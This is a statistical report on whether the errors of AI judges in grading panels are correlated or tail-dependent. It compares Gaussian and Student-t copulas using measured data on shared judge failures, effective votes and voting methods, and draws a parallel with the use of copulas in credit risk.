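Tail dependence and tail independence can be hard to distinguish in real data. In *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence*, Leonelli and Gamerman (2026) studied daily peaks of fine particles and ozone at a station in Beijing. Their model gave a probability of 0.96 that the two pollutants are tail-independent, yet both exceeded their 0.9-quantiles on about two and a half days per warm season. In their simulations, the difference between tail dependence and strong tail independence also became clear only slowly as the sample size grew.

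Linear and rank correlation do not distinguish the copulas either. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) simulated 5,000 pairs with normal margins from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which has only upper tail dependence. They chose the settings so that both samples had a linear correlation of about 0.7 and nearly the same rank correlation. Both values exceeded 2 in 43 Gaussian pairs and 70 Gumbel pairs, and both exceeded 3 in 1 Gaussian pair and 5 Gumbel pairs.

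AI developers can run into the same problem when they check synthetic data. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) proposes comparing the covariances of real and generated data, and gives Gaussian and t copulas as an example of a difference in joint extremes that this comparison cannot detect.

### Equal tails and opposite extremes

A Student-t copula makes two predictions that many other forms of tail dependence do not.

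The Student-t copula links upper and lower extremes equally strongly. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives one formula for both tail dependence coefficients and attributes the symmetry to the elliptical shape of the joint distribution. In this model, if λ is 0.25 for judges' far too generous grades, it must also be 0.25 for their far too harsh ones. By contrast, the Gumbel copula links only the upper extremes, and the Clayton copula only the lower ones.

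This symmetry may not hold for AI judges. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, padded lists led both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 to prefer an answer that was no better. It is less obvious what would make several judges far too harsh together just as often. If their errors are linked at only one end, the Student-t copula is the wrong model, even though the judges do fail together at that end.

The t copula also predicts an excess of extremes in opposite directions, like those of judges A and C in the example. Reversing the sign of one judge's error changes ρ to −ρ and leaves everything else the same, so putting −ρ into the formula gives the coefficient for these opposite extremes. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root becomes √(5 × 1.5/0.5) = 3.87 and λ is about 0.01, compared with 0 for the Gaussian copula.

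A coefficient of 0.01 is small, but it implies far more opposite extremes than the Gaussian copula does. The t copula predicts that one judge will be in its most generous 1% and the other in its harshest 1% on about three in 10,000 graded answers. The Gaussian copula with the same correlation predicts this on about one in three million. A handful of such cases among 10,000 answers would be strong evidence against a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, if we could rule out clerical errors such as a reversed scale.

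These predictions matter because several models can fit the same corner of the data. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil (2005) derived two copulas that describe the t copula's extremes, one for the largest values in big samples and one for pairs that both fall below an ever lower threshold. They found that, for practical purposes, the Gumbel copula approximates the first and the Clayton copula approximates the second. If we looked only at grades that were far too generous, we could find convincing tail dependence and still have little reason to prefer a Student-t copula.

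### A confusing item as a shared scale

The shared divisor has a plausible counterpart in grading. Suppose a law essay reaches the right conclusion but relies on a repealed statute, and the marking scheme does not specify how much this matters. One judge might give it 9 out of 10 and another 2, although both are usually within half a point of the reference on a clear answer. The item widens the spread of all the judges' errors at once, as a small S does, without pushing them in the same direction.

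This is the best argument for applying a Student-t copula to judges. It doesn't require them to interact, share training data or have a common bias. It also explains how judges that look uncorrelated on an ordinary benchmark could still make their worst errors on the same answers.

If the model is right, averaging helps less than it seems to. With nine judges and ρ = 0, averaging reduces the typical error to a third of a single judge's, whether S is large or small. But the same S also divides the average, so the panel's error follows a Student-t distribution with the same ν. Relative to its usual error, the panel is exactly as prone to outliers as each judge. If the judges' Student-t errors were independent, outliers would become rarer relative to the panel's usual error, because one judge's extreme error would normally be averaged with eight ordinary ones.

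However, confusing items do not by themselves imply tail dependence. Suppose that two judges score out of 100, and that 5% of items are confusing and the rest are clear. Within each kind of item, the judges' errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 point on clear items and 5 points on confusing ones. Each judge is then more than 4 points too generous on about 1% of items, nearly all of them confusing. When one judge makes such an error, the other does too about 21% of the time, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent overall.

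That is more than twice the rate for the t copula with ν = 4 and ρ = 0, even though λ is 0 here. The rate falls to about 2% for errors of more than 10 points and to about 0.1% for errors of more than 15. Once we are certain that an item is confusing, we learn nothing more about one judge from a still larger error by the other. True tail dependence would require some items to be far more confusing than these, others far more confusing still, and so on, with their frequencies following a power law, so the usual division of a benchmark into easy and hard questions would not be enough.

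A wrong reference grade adds the same amount to every judge's measured error instead of multiplying the errors, so any tail dependence it produces links only errors in the same direction. An excess of extreme errors in opposite directions would therefore suggest a shared scale, while the absence of that excess would fit a shared shift better.

The judges may not all share one scale variable. An ambiguous marking scheme could confuse every model, but an essay in a rare dialect might confuse only the smaller ones. Demarta and McNeil propose a grouped t copula for data too varied for a single ν, and a skewed t copula that lets the two tails differ. Both have more parameters to estimate from a limited number of extreme errors.

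Cong and colleagues found a weak link between the residual sizes of AI judges and humans, but this does not show whether AI judges share a scale with one another, which is what matters for a panel.

### The precedent in credit risk

Banks and rating agencies once relied on Gaussian copulas to model collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds whose income goes to investors in order of priority. In a typical CDO, the most senior investors began to lose money only after about 20% of the bundle had defaulted. Their safety depended on the loans or bonds not defaulting together, much as a panel's accuracy depends on its judges not making mistakes together.

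David Li proposed in 2000 to model the joint distribution of default times with a copula. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, Li used the Gaussian copula only as an example, but it became the standard choice. In the common version, each borrower's financial health is

√ρ × (state of the market) + √(1 − ρ) × (the borrower's own luck),

where both ingredients are independent standard normal variables. The borrower defaults if the total falls below a threshold. The model was simple and fast, and needed only one correlation for the whole bundle. By the end of 2004, Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had all adopted it.

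After the crisis of 2007–2008, *Wired* magazine called Li's work "the formula that killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts accepted part of the criticism, because defaults cluster during a crisis and a model with λ = 0 does not represent this adequately. They thought that many companies would have avoided the top-rated parts of CDOs if they had also tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula. Embrechts had already explained the flaw in a 1998 report with two co-authors and in a talk in New York in March 1999.

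But they rejected the idea that one formula had caused the crisis. Lenders had lowered their standards because they could sell the loans on, so the bundles contained worse loans than before. Risk managers had modelled the American housing market badly, and many people believed house prices could only rise. A better copula would not have corrected these mistakes. *Global financial crisis risk transfer insurance layers and lack of reinsurance culture* notes that later research has also looked more closely at organisational causes.

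Suppose two loans each have a 1% chance of default. Under a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.2, the second loan defaults in about 3.4% of the cases in which the first does. If the true correlation is 0.5, the figure is 13%, nearly four times as high. Replacing the Gaussian copula with a t copula with ν = 4 at that correlation raises it to 29%, a little more than double. At this default level, the wrong correlation changes the figure by a larger factor than the wrong copula does. Likewise, for a panel of judges, using a correlation estimated from easy items could be a bigger mistake than using a Gaussian copula.

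The Gaussian model did include a common cause, the state of the market, similar to the shared factor in the simulation by Sasahara and colleagues. But in Donnelly and Embrechts's view, it lacked any account of the economic forces behind the defaults, which made it hard to test what a particular shock would do. A copula fitted to judges' errors would have the same weakness. It could reproduce how often the judges failed together on past questions, yet fail to predict that a new type of question would mislead them all.

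## What has been measured about shared errors among AI judges

Kohli's experiment is the most detailed measurement to date of how far a panel of AI judges falls short of independence. Its nine judges, from seven developers, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each item, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people labelled each one, and Kohli used the most common human label as the reference.

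Kohli drew 1,000 items equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, so the sample was fairly hard. Qwen3-32B, the best judge, was wrong on 28% of items, and GPT-4o-mini, the worst, on 36%. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs. It ranged from 0.161, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.603, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

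### Effective votes

Kohli expressed this correlation as a number of judges, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do, because people who live together tend to give similar answers.

Suppose that k judges' errors each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

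σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The nine judges in Kohli's panel have an average correlation r of 0.391, so they provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The first five judges alone provide about 1.95. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can never raise the total above 1/r, which is about 2.6.

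Kish's formula describes only the spread of an average, so a panel worth two votes by that formula can still differ from two independent judges in how often its members are all wrong or all right. Two independent judges with this panel's average error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items and both right on about 46%. The panel's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% and all right on 29%.

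### Unanimous verdicts

If the nine judges made errors independently, all nine would be wrong on about 0.04 items per 1,000, which is the product of their error rates multiplied by 1,000. They were all wrong on 51, about 1,300 times as many. They also all answered correctly on 290 items, ten times the 29 that independence predicts.

The judges could all be wrong about an item without agreeing, because there were two wrong labels to choose from. They were unanimous on 319 items and correct on 90.9% of these, so they all chose the same wrong label on 29. On the other 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, they disagreed with one another, which gave some warning of an error.

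Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed. But about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, while Kohli estimates that the rate for independent judges would be about one in 5,000.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual habits would have been right on 94.0%, 22 percentage points higher than the actual vote (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 24.1).

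### How much item difficulty explains

Some of this shortfall could arise because hard items are hard for every judge, so Kohli built difficulty into the prediction. Kohli split the 1,000 items into thirds by how much the human labellers disagreed, then counted how often each judge in each third gave each answer for each correct label. A simulation drew the nine votes on every item independently from these frequencies, 10,000 times over. The simulated judges did worse on items that divided people, but their errors were otherwise unrelated.

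Adjusting for difficulty in this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Using ten groups of items instead of three raised the share explained to 13.5%, and to as much as a third on other data sets.

A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. This preserved each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty, but removed any other link between judges. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the observed 0.391.

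Both tests measure difficulty by how much people disagree, so they rule out only the difficulty that models share with people as an explanation for joint failures. This is their main weakness. An item can be obvious to people but mislead every model, perhaps because its wording resembles a common pattern in the training data. Both tests would count such an item as easy, and the joint failures it caused would look like unexplained dependence even if the judges were independent given the item.

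The reference labels are also least reliable where the panel failed most. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the human labellers agreed on any one label. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of these failures were answers that a large minority of people also gave.

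Ambiguity cannot explain all of the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.30. The joint failures also leaned toward one label. In about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole sample.

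### The same result on other tasks

Kohli repeated the experiment with other sentence pairs, with a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations, and with RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two AI responses. RewardBench is the closest of the four to what judges do in practice.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Prediction if independent |
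|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Other sentence pairs | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better AI response | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best judge clearly beat the panel. But nobody knows which judge is best without reference labels, and a panel still protects against choosing a poor one.

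Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers made little difference, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Does it help to mix developers?

Choosing judges from different companies, a common recommendation, helped very little in Kohli's data. Two judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven, apparently because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

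*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested whether AI judges could check statements about products, such as that a laptop stand is silver, against the products' descriptions. It used seven models from seven companies with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges, and ran all of them on 12,726 products in four languages. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent judges.

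In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the correlation between judges was much higher within families (0.53) than between them (0.34). The difference is probably larger than in Kohli's study because each of their "families" is one model with three prompts, while Kohli's same-company pairs are different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Rewording a prompt produces a much less independent judge than switching to another model. By the Kish formula, seven judges, one from each family, with a correlation of 0.34 are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes, so the other 14 judges added only about 0.3 votes.

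This panel beat its best member, 95.2% to 92.1%, but Kohli's panel did not. Two panels with similar numbers of effective votes can therefore differ in whether they outperform their best member.

The reference labels favoured the panel, however. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, which happened for 88.9% of products. On those products the majority was right by definition, and any judge that disagreed was wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, none of which had the panel's unanimous support, so the labels are mostly sound. But a mistake that the panel shared with the generator would count as a success, so the measured correlation may be too low.

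### When two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, most of them answering multiple-choice questions rather than grading. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

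This measure differs from error correlation. Two models could fail independently of each other and still always pick the same wrong option when both fail. Their error correlation would then be zero, but their agreement when both are wrong would be 100%.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of each model's errors and the other two attract 15% each. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they would still pick the same answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Much of the 60% could therefore come from how the questions were written. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to being correct.

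Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement on errors varied between pairs of models with their accuracy and developer. On the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. This rose to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only two percentage points. On the other leaderboard, having the same developer added about seven points, and having the same underlying architecture added about eight.

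More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for anyone building a panel from the best available models. Part of this may be a selection effect. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with an especially plausible wrong answer or an incorrect answer key.

Some models that look unrelated may hardly differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

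They also used each company's most accurate model to judge the others, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated weaker models because shared wrong answers counted as correct, and underestimated stronger models because right answers that the judge had missed counted as wrong.

In a third data set, 20 models graded how well résumés matched job descriptions from 1 to 10, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' errors, measured as the difference from the human rating, had a pairwise correlation of about 0.65. By the Kish formula, 20 judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

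Noise in the human ratings raises this figure. But noise alone would produce a correlation of 0.65 only if its variance were almost twice that of a model's own errors. That is possible when people rate something as subjective as a résumé. Collecting more than one human rating per pair would help show how much of the correlation comes from noise.

### Shared ignorance

Judges can also fail together because they all lack the same information. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered a number or a name in 600 true statements and asked three small models to judge from memory whether each statement was true. The correlation between their false acceptances was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names, close to the figure for Kohli's much larger models.

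When the same three judges also saw a trusted reference text for each statement, the correlation fell to about zero, and they no longer unanimously accepted any false statements. This was an easy test, because the reference directly contradicted the altered detail. With 190 false scientific claims, unanimous false acceptances fell from ten to none, but the correlation was still 0.25 when the judges saw the relevant passage and 0.11 when they saw the whole abstract.

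The correlation therefore depends on the information the judges have, so a figure from one task is weak evidence about a panel that works with different information. But reference material does not always prevent shared errors. The newer models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested had explicit grading criteria and still repeated 96% of another grader's most confident errors.

### Modelling the votes directly

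If judges' votes are dependent, a voting method could try to use that dependence, but Kohli's attempts mostly failed. The Dawid-Skene method reached 70.7% on the main test, less than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on the task with two explanations. Kohli concluded that the problem lies in the judges, not in how their votes are combined.

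Balasubramanian and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Each judge's vote J is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For answers that deserve a given label, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

exp(sum of hⱼJⱼ over all judges + sum of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ over all pairs).

The number hⱼ sets judge j's own tendency to vote "pass", and Wⱼₖ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to pass an answer together. If every W is zero, the judges' votes are independent given the label.

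If two judges have h = −1 each and W = 2, the pattern with two "fail" votes has weight 1, each of the two split patterns has weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and the pattern with two "pass" votes has weight e⁻²⁺² = 1. Each judge then passes half of the answers, but the two agree 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they voted independently.

Suppose the judges behave this way on good answers, but like two independent coins on bad ones. Neither judge's vote alone is evidence of whether an answer is good, but their agreement is, because they agree more often on good answers. If half of all answers are good, agreement raises the probability that an answer is good from 50% to 59%, even when both judges voted "fail". A method that assumes the votes are independent given the label cannot learn this effect.

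Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the disadvantage of assuming independence can persist however large the panel grows. In one of their constructions, every judge is individually better than chance, but nearly all of them vote "fail" together on some answers that deserve a pass. If the judges are assumed to be independent, these votes count as overwhelming evidence for the wrong label. But such one-sided votes occur only on answers that deserve a pass, so a method that uses the true dependence between judges can label those answers correctly, and its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows.

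Two versions of the model were tested on real data. In the simpler one, the links between judges are the same for good and bad answers, so the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote with corrected weights. In the fuller version, the links depend on the correct label, so the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree. Both are fitted to the votes alone, without reference labels.

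Six judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The table gives average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted majority, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same links for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, links depend on the label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

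The fuller model gained seven or eight points over the weighted majority on every task. This suggests that Kohli's conclusion was too pessimistic. However, the two studies used different tasks and mostly different judges, and nobody has run both sets of methods on the same votes. Effective votes measure how steady an average is, but the pattern of agreement between judges can contain information that an average discards. The fuller model also has more to estimate, with 21 numbers per label for six judges and 45 for nine, so it needs many graded items.

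The gain is evidence for modelling dependence, but not for any particular copula, because the Ising model works directly with pass-or-fail votes and has no underlying scale on which one error could be more extreme than another.

### Correlation or tail dependence?

The evidence against independence is overwhelming, but none of the summary figures in these studies can distinguish ordinary correlation from tail dependence.

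The number of effective votes depends only on the number of judges and their average correlation. Suppose nine judges have hidden errors with a correlation of 0.5, and each gets an item wrong when its hidden error is above the median. Whether the copula is Gaussian or Student-t, any two judges are both wrong on a third of items, their pass-or-fail errors have a correlation of 1/3, and the panel has 2.45 effective votes. But the tail dependence coefficient is 0 under the Gaussian copula and 0.25 under a t copula with four degrees of freedom.

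Kohli's count of 51 joint failures is more informative than the average correlation, but comparing it with the 0.04 expected under independence only rules out independence. A Gaussian copula would also predict far more than 0.04 joint failures, and finding out how many requires a separate calculation.

In Zhou and Lin's results, the rarer the joint error, the more its rate exceeded the rate expected under independence. Among false statements that a stronger model could detect, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with an altered number, about 3 times the rate under independence. They accepted 3.1% of those with an altered name, or 18 times the independent rate, and one of the 296 with a third kind of alteration, or 55 times the independent rate. These rising ratios do not by themselves show linked extremes, because the correlation was lowest in the third group and a Gaussian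 copula produces the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.5, the copula's ratio to independence rises from about 3 in the top 10% of errors to about 50 in the top 0.1%.

Two of these studies used scales on which errors have a size as well as a direction, but their summary figures do not settle the question either. Rao and Callison-Burch's 96% covers the errors a grader was most confident about, which may not be its largest. Kim and colleagues summarised the résumé errors with a linear correlation, which cannot reveal tail dependence. The résumé ratings could be more informative, but with 450 human grades, each model has only about 22 errors in its most generous 5%.

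## What pass-or-fail grades can and cannot reveal

Most measurements of shared error record only whether each judge was right or wrong, so they show how often two judges fail together but not how badly. To look for tail dependence in these measurements, we have to assume a hidden continuous scale behind each verdict, on which some errors are worse than others. We then have to ask how much we can infer from the verdicts about the copula on that scale.

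### One point on the copula

Take an average pair from Kohli's nine judges. Each judge is wrong on 32.5% of items. With an error correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675 = 0.191 of them. These two figures determine the whole table:

| | Judge B wrong | Judge B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A wrong | 19.1% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| Judge A right | 13.4% | 54.1% | 67.5% |
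| Total | 32.5% | 67.5% | 100% |

Suppose each judge has a hidden score for every item, the lowest 32.5% of its scores are errors, and the worst errors are at the bottom. The table then gives one value of the copula, C(0.325, 0.325) = 0.191. All copulas take the same values on the edges of the unit square, so this interior value is all the table adds, and any copula that has it fits the data perfectly. *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) uses this two-by-two case as its extreme example of what goes wrong with Sklar's theorem when data are discrete.

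The lower tail dependence coefficient λ depends only on ranks close to 0, and the table has no information about any rank below 0.325. The table is therefore compatible with any λ from 0 to 1. If the two judges' ranks are identical from 0 to 0.191, and each judge's remaining, milder errors fall on items that the other got right, their worst errors always coincide and λ = 1. If instead each judge's worst errors, with ranks from 0 to 0.134, fall on items that the other got right, and the judges share only the milder errors, their worst errors never coincide and λ = 0. Both copulas produce exactly the table above, as do mixtures of them, which give every λ in between.

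Even the general strength of the dependence is uncertain. Kendall's tau is the probability that two hidden scales put a random pair of items in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Genest and Neslehova derive the limits that a two-by-two table sets on it. When the judges have equal error rates, these are

4 × (both wrong) × (both right) − 1 ≤ tau ≤ 1 − 4 × (only A wrong)².

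For Kohli's average pair, tau could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.93. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and the two limits are at least 1 apart for every possible table. Grading a million items would give a very precise estimate of the 19.1% but leave this range almost unchanged.

Two judges' pass-or-fail verdicts can be exactly independent even when their most extreme errors often coincide. Genest and Neslehova consider two variables that behave like independent fair coins. One copula that fits them is an equal mixture of perfect agreement and perfect opposition. Under this mixture, half of one judge's most extreme errors coincide with the other's, so λ is 0.5.

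### Hidden variables and latent correlation

To get further, we have to assume a shape for the copula. The usual choice is the threshold model, in which a judge errs on an item when a hidden standard normal variable Z falls below a cut-off τ. The cut-off is τ = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the judge's error rate and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 0.325 gives τ = −0.454.

The latent correlation is the correlation ρ between two judges' hidden variables that makes

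P(Z₁ < τ and Z₂ < τ) = 0.191.

The solution, called the tetrachoric correlation, is about 0.59. Karl Pearson introduced this method in 1900 for characteristics that people sort into two classes but might vary continuously underneath. Because the hidden variables are jointly normal, the threshold model is a Gaussian copula applied to pass-or-fail data.

Although pass-or-fail grades do not determine a unique copula, Genest and Neslehova note that two pass-or-fail variables are enough to estimate the parameter of a chosen one-parameter family by maximum likelihood. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, but only if the true copula belongs to that family. A single pair of judges cannot test this condition, because a model with one free parameter can match one number whether or not the model is right.

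The latent correlation of 0.59 is much higher than the error correlation of 0.391, although both describe the same table. The error correlation depends on how often the judges err as well as on how closely their errors are related. If two judges with a latent correlation of 0.59 each erred on only 1% of items, their error correlation would be 0.17. If one judge erred on 10% of items and another on 30%, their error correlation could not exceed 0.51, even if the second judge erred on every item the first got wrong.

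This affects comparisons between tasks. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was 0.440 on RewardBench and 0.391 on the main test. The gap in latent correlation may be larger, because the judges were far more accurate on RewardBench. If a typical judge erred on 10% of the items there, the latent correlation would be about 0.73, compared with 0.59 on the main test.

A Student-t copula can match the same table. A judge then errs when Z/S falls below a cut-off, where all the judges share the divisor S. With four degrees of freedom, the cut-off is −0.490, and a correlation of about 0.58 gives a both-wrong rate of 19.1%.

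Pass-or-fail grades from one pair of judges can't be evidence for the Gaussian copula over the t copula, or the reverse, whatever the judges' error rates. Under either copula, with any fixed ν for the t, as ρ rises from −1 to 1, the share of items on which both judges err rises continuously from the lowest value their error rates allow to the highest. Each copula therefore matches the observed share at exactly one value of ρ.

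At an error rate of 32.5%, the t copula's tail dependence also barely shows in pass-or-fail grades. Two judges whose hidden variables have ρ = 0 and ν = 4 would both be wrong on 10.9% of items, compared with 10.6% if they were independent. The correlation between their errors would be less than 0.02.

### A Gaussian copula for model errors

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, applied the threshold model to language models. They turned each of 4,183 multiple-choice medical questions into two statements, one proposing the correct answer and the other a wrong answer. Twelve models, including GPT-5-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each proposed answer as right or wrong. This task is close to pass-or-fail grading without a reference, although Turkmen and colleagues treat it as question answering.

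They estimated a latent correlation for each of the 66 pairs of models, and the average was 0.55. The correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. On a set of film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative, the average was 0.90, although every model classified more than 90% of the reviews correctly.

Turkmen and colleagues used the model to work out how much a very large panel could achieve. Suppose all the models have the same error rate and every pair has the same latent correlation ρ. We can then write each hidden variable as

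Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ,

where U belongs to the item and ξⱼ to the model, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. This is the formula that banks used for borrowers, with the item in place of the market. A low U means a hard item. Once we know U, the models err independently, each with probability

p(U) = Φ((τ − √ρ × U) / √(1 − ρ)).

As the panel grows, the share of models that are wrong about an item settles at p(U). The majority is therefore wrong on exactly those items for which p(U) is above one half, which happens when U is below τ/√ρ. So the error rate of the majority cannot fall below

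Φ(τ / √ρ).

If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.55, then τ is −0.842 and the floor is Φ(−1.13), so an infinite panel would reduce the error rate from 20% to about 13%. If each model is right on 94% of film reviews and ρ is 0.90, an infinite panel would reduce the error rate only from 6% to about 5%.

No other way of counting the votes can beat this floor, because the majority is already the best guess in this symmetrical model. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which require the links between judges to be the same for good and bad answers. The fuller Ising model of Balasubramanian and colleagues allows those links to differ.

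In practice, combining models reduced errors only slightly. Turkmen and colleagues proposed a method that adds one model at a time, choosing whichever contributes the most new information about the correct answer. Its best error rate on the medical statements was 16.3%, using five models, compared with about 17% for GPT-5-chat alone.

Turkmen and colleagues also tested whether a Gaussian copula describes the errors. After fitting the 66 latent correlations, they simulated errors from the model and compared them with the real ones. The rate at which each pair failed together matched because they had used those rates to fit the model. They then compared how many models were wrong about the same statement, which is a harder test because the pairwise rates do not determine that number. The simulated and observed histograms were very similar. In both, zero was the most common count, and counts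 of nine or more were rare. They concluded that the Gaussian copula is an appropriate model for these errors.

This is good evidence that a Gaussian copula is adequate for 12 models on this task, but much weaker evidence against tail dependence. A histogram is a poor way to judge the rarest outcomes, since a bar twice as high as it should be still looks tiny. More importantly, the comparison included no simulations from any other copula, so it does not show whether a tail-dependent one would have looked different.

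### Testing two copulas on nine judges

In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all nine were right on 290. The following calculation, which is new to this report, tests how well each copula predicts those two counts. The predictions use only Kohli's published averages, not the counts themselves, and treat the judges as interchangeable, with an error rate of 0.325 for each judge and a both-wrong rate of 0.191 for each pair.

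For the Gaussian copula, ρ is 0.59. Given U, the probability that all nine judges are wrong is p(U)⁹, and we average this over all values of U:

P(all wrong) = ∫ Φ((τ − √ρ u) / √(1 − ρ))⁹ φ(u) du,

where φ is the standard normal density and τ is −0.454. The result is about 5.0%, or 50 items in 1,000. Replacing Φ(…) by 1 − Φ(…) gives the probability that all nine are right, which is about 28%.

For the t copula, we also have to average over the shared divisor. With cut-off c,

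P(all wrong) = ∫∫ Φ((c s − √ρ u) / √(1 − ρ))⁹ φ(u) g(s) du ds,

where g is the density of S. For ν = 4, c is −0.490, ρ is 0.58 and g(s) = 8s³ exp(−2s²). The answer is again about 5.0%. With two degrees of freedom, which link the extremes even more strongly, it barely changes:

| Copula | Latent correlation | All nine wrong | All nine right | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.004% | 2.9% | 0 |
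| Gaussian | 0.59 | 5.0% | 28% | 0 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.58 | 5.0% | 28% | 0.30 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 0.57 | 5.0% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Observed | | 5.1% | 29.0% | |

Ordinary correlation can explain the 51 joint failures without any tail dependence. But the count doesn't rule out tail dependence, because copulas with λ of 0, 0.30 and 0.43 all predict about 50. The differences between these predictions are much smaller than the sampling error, which alone could put the count anywhere from roughly 37 to 65.

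An error rate of 32.5% puts the cut-off near the middle of the hidden scale. Dividing every judge's hidden variable by a small S moves it away from zero, which turns a mild error into a severe one. This rarely turns a correct verdict into an error, because the division never changes the sign of Z and the cut-off is close to zero. A pass-or-fail record counts mild and severe errors the same way.

In the Gaussian model, joint failures also have a simple explanation: items vary widely in difficulty. Each judge errs with a probability of about 24% on an item of median difficulty and at least 80% on the hardest tenth of items. The judges err independently given U, so the explanation requires no direct link between them. Kohli's adjustment for human disagreement explained little of the panel's shortfall, so this difficulty would have to be mostly specific to language models.

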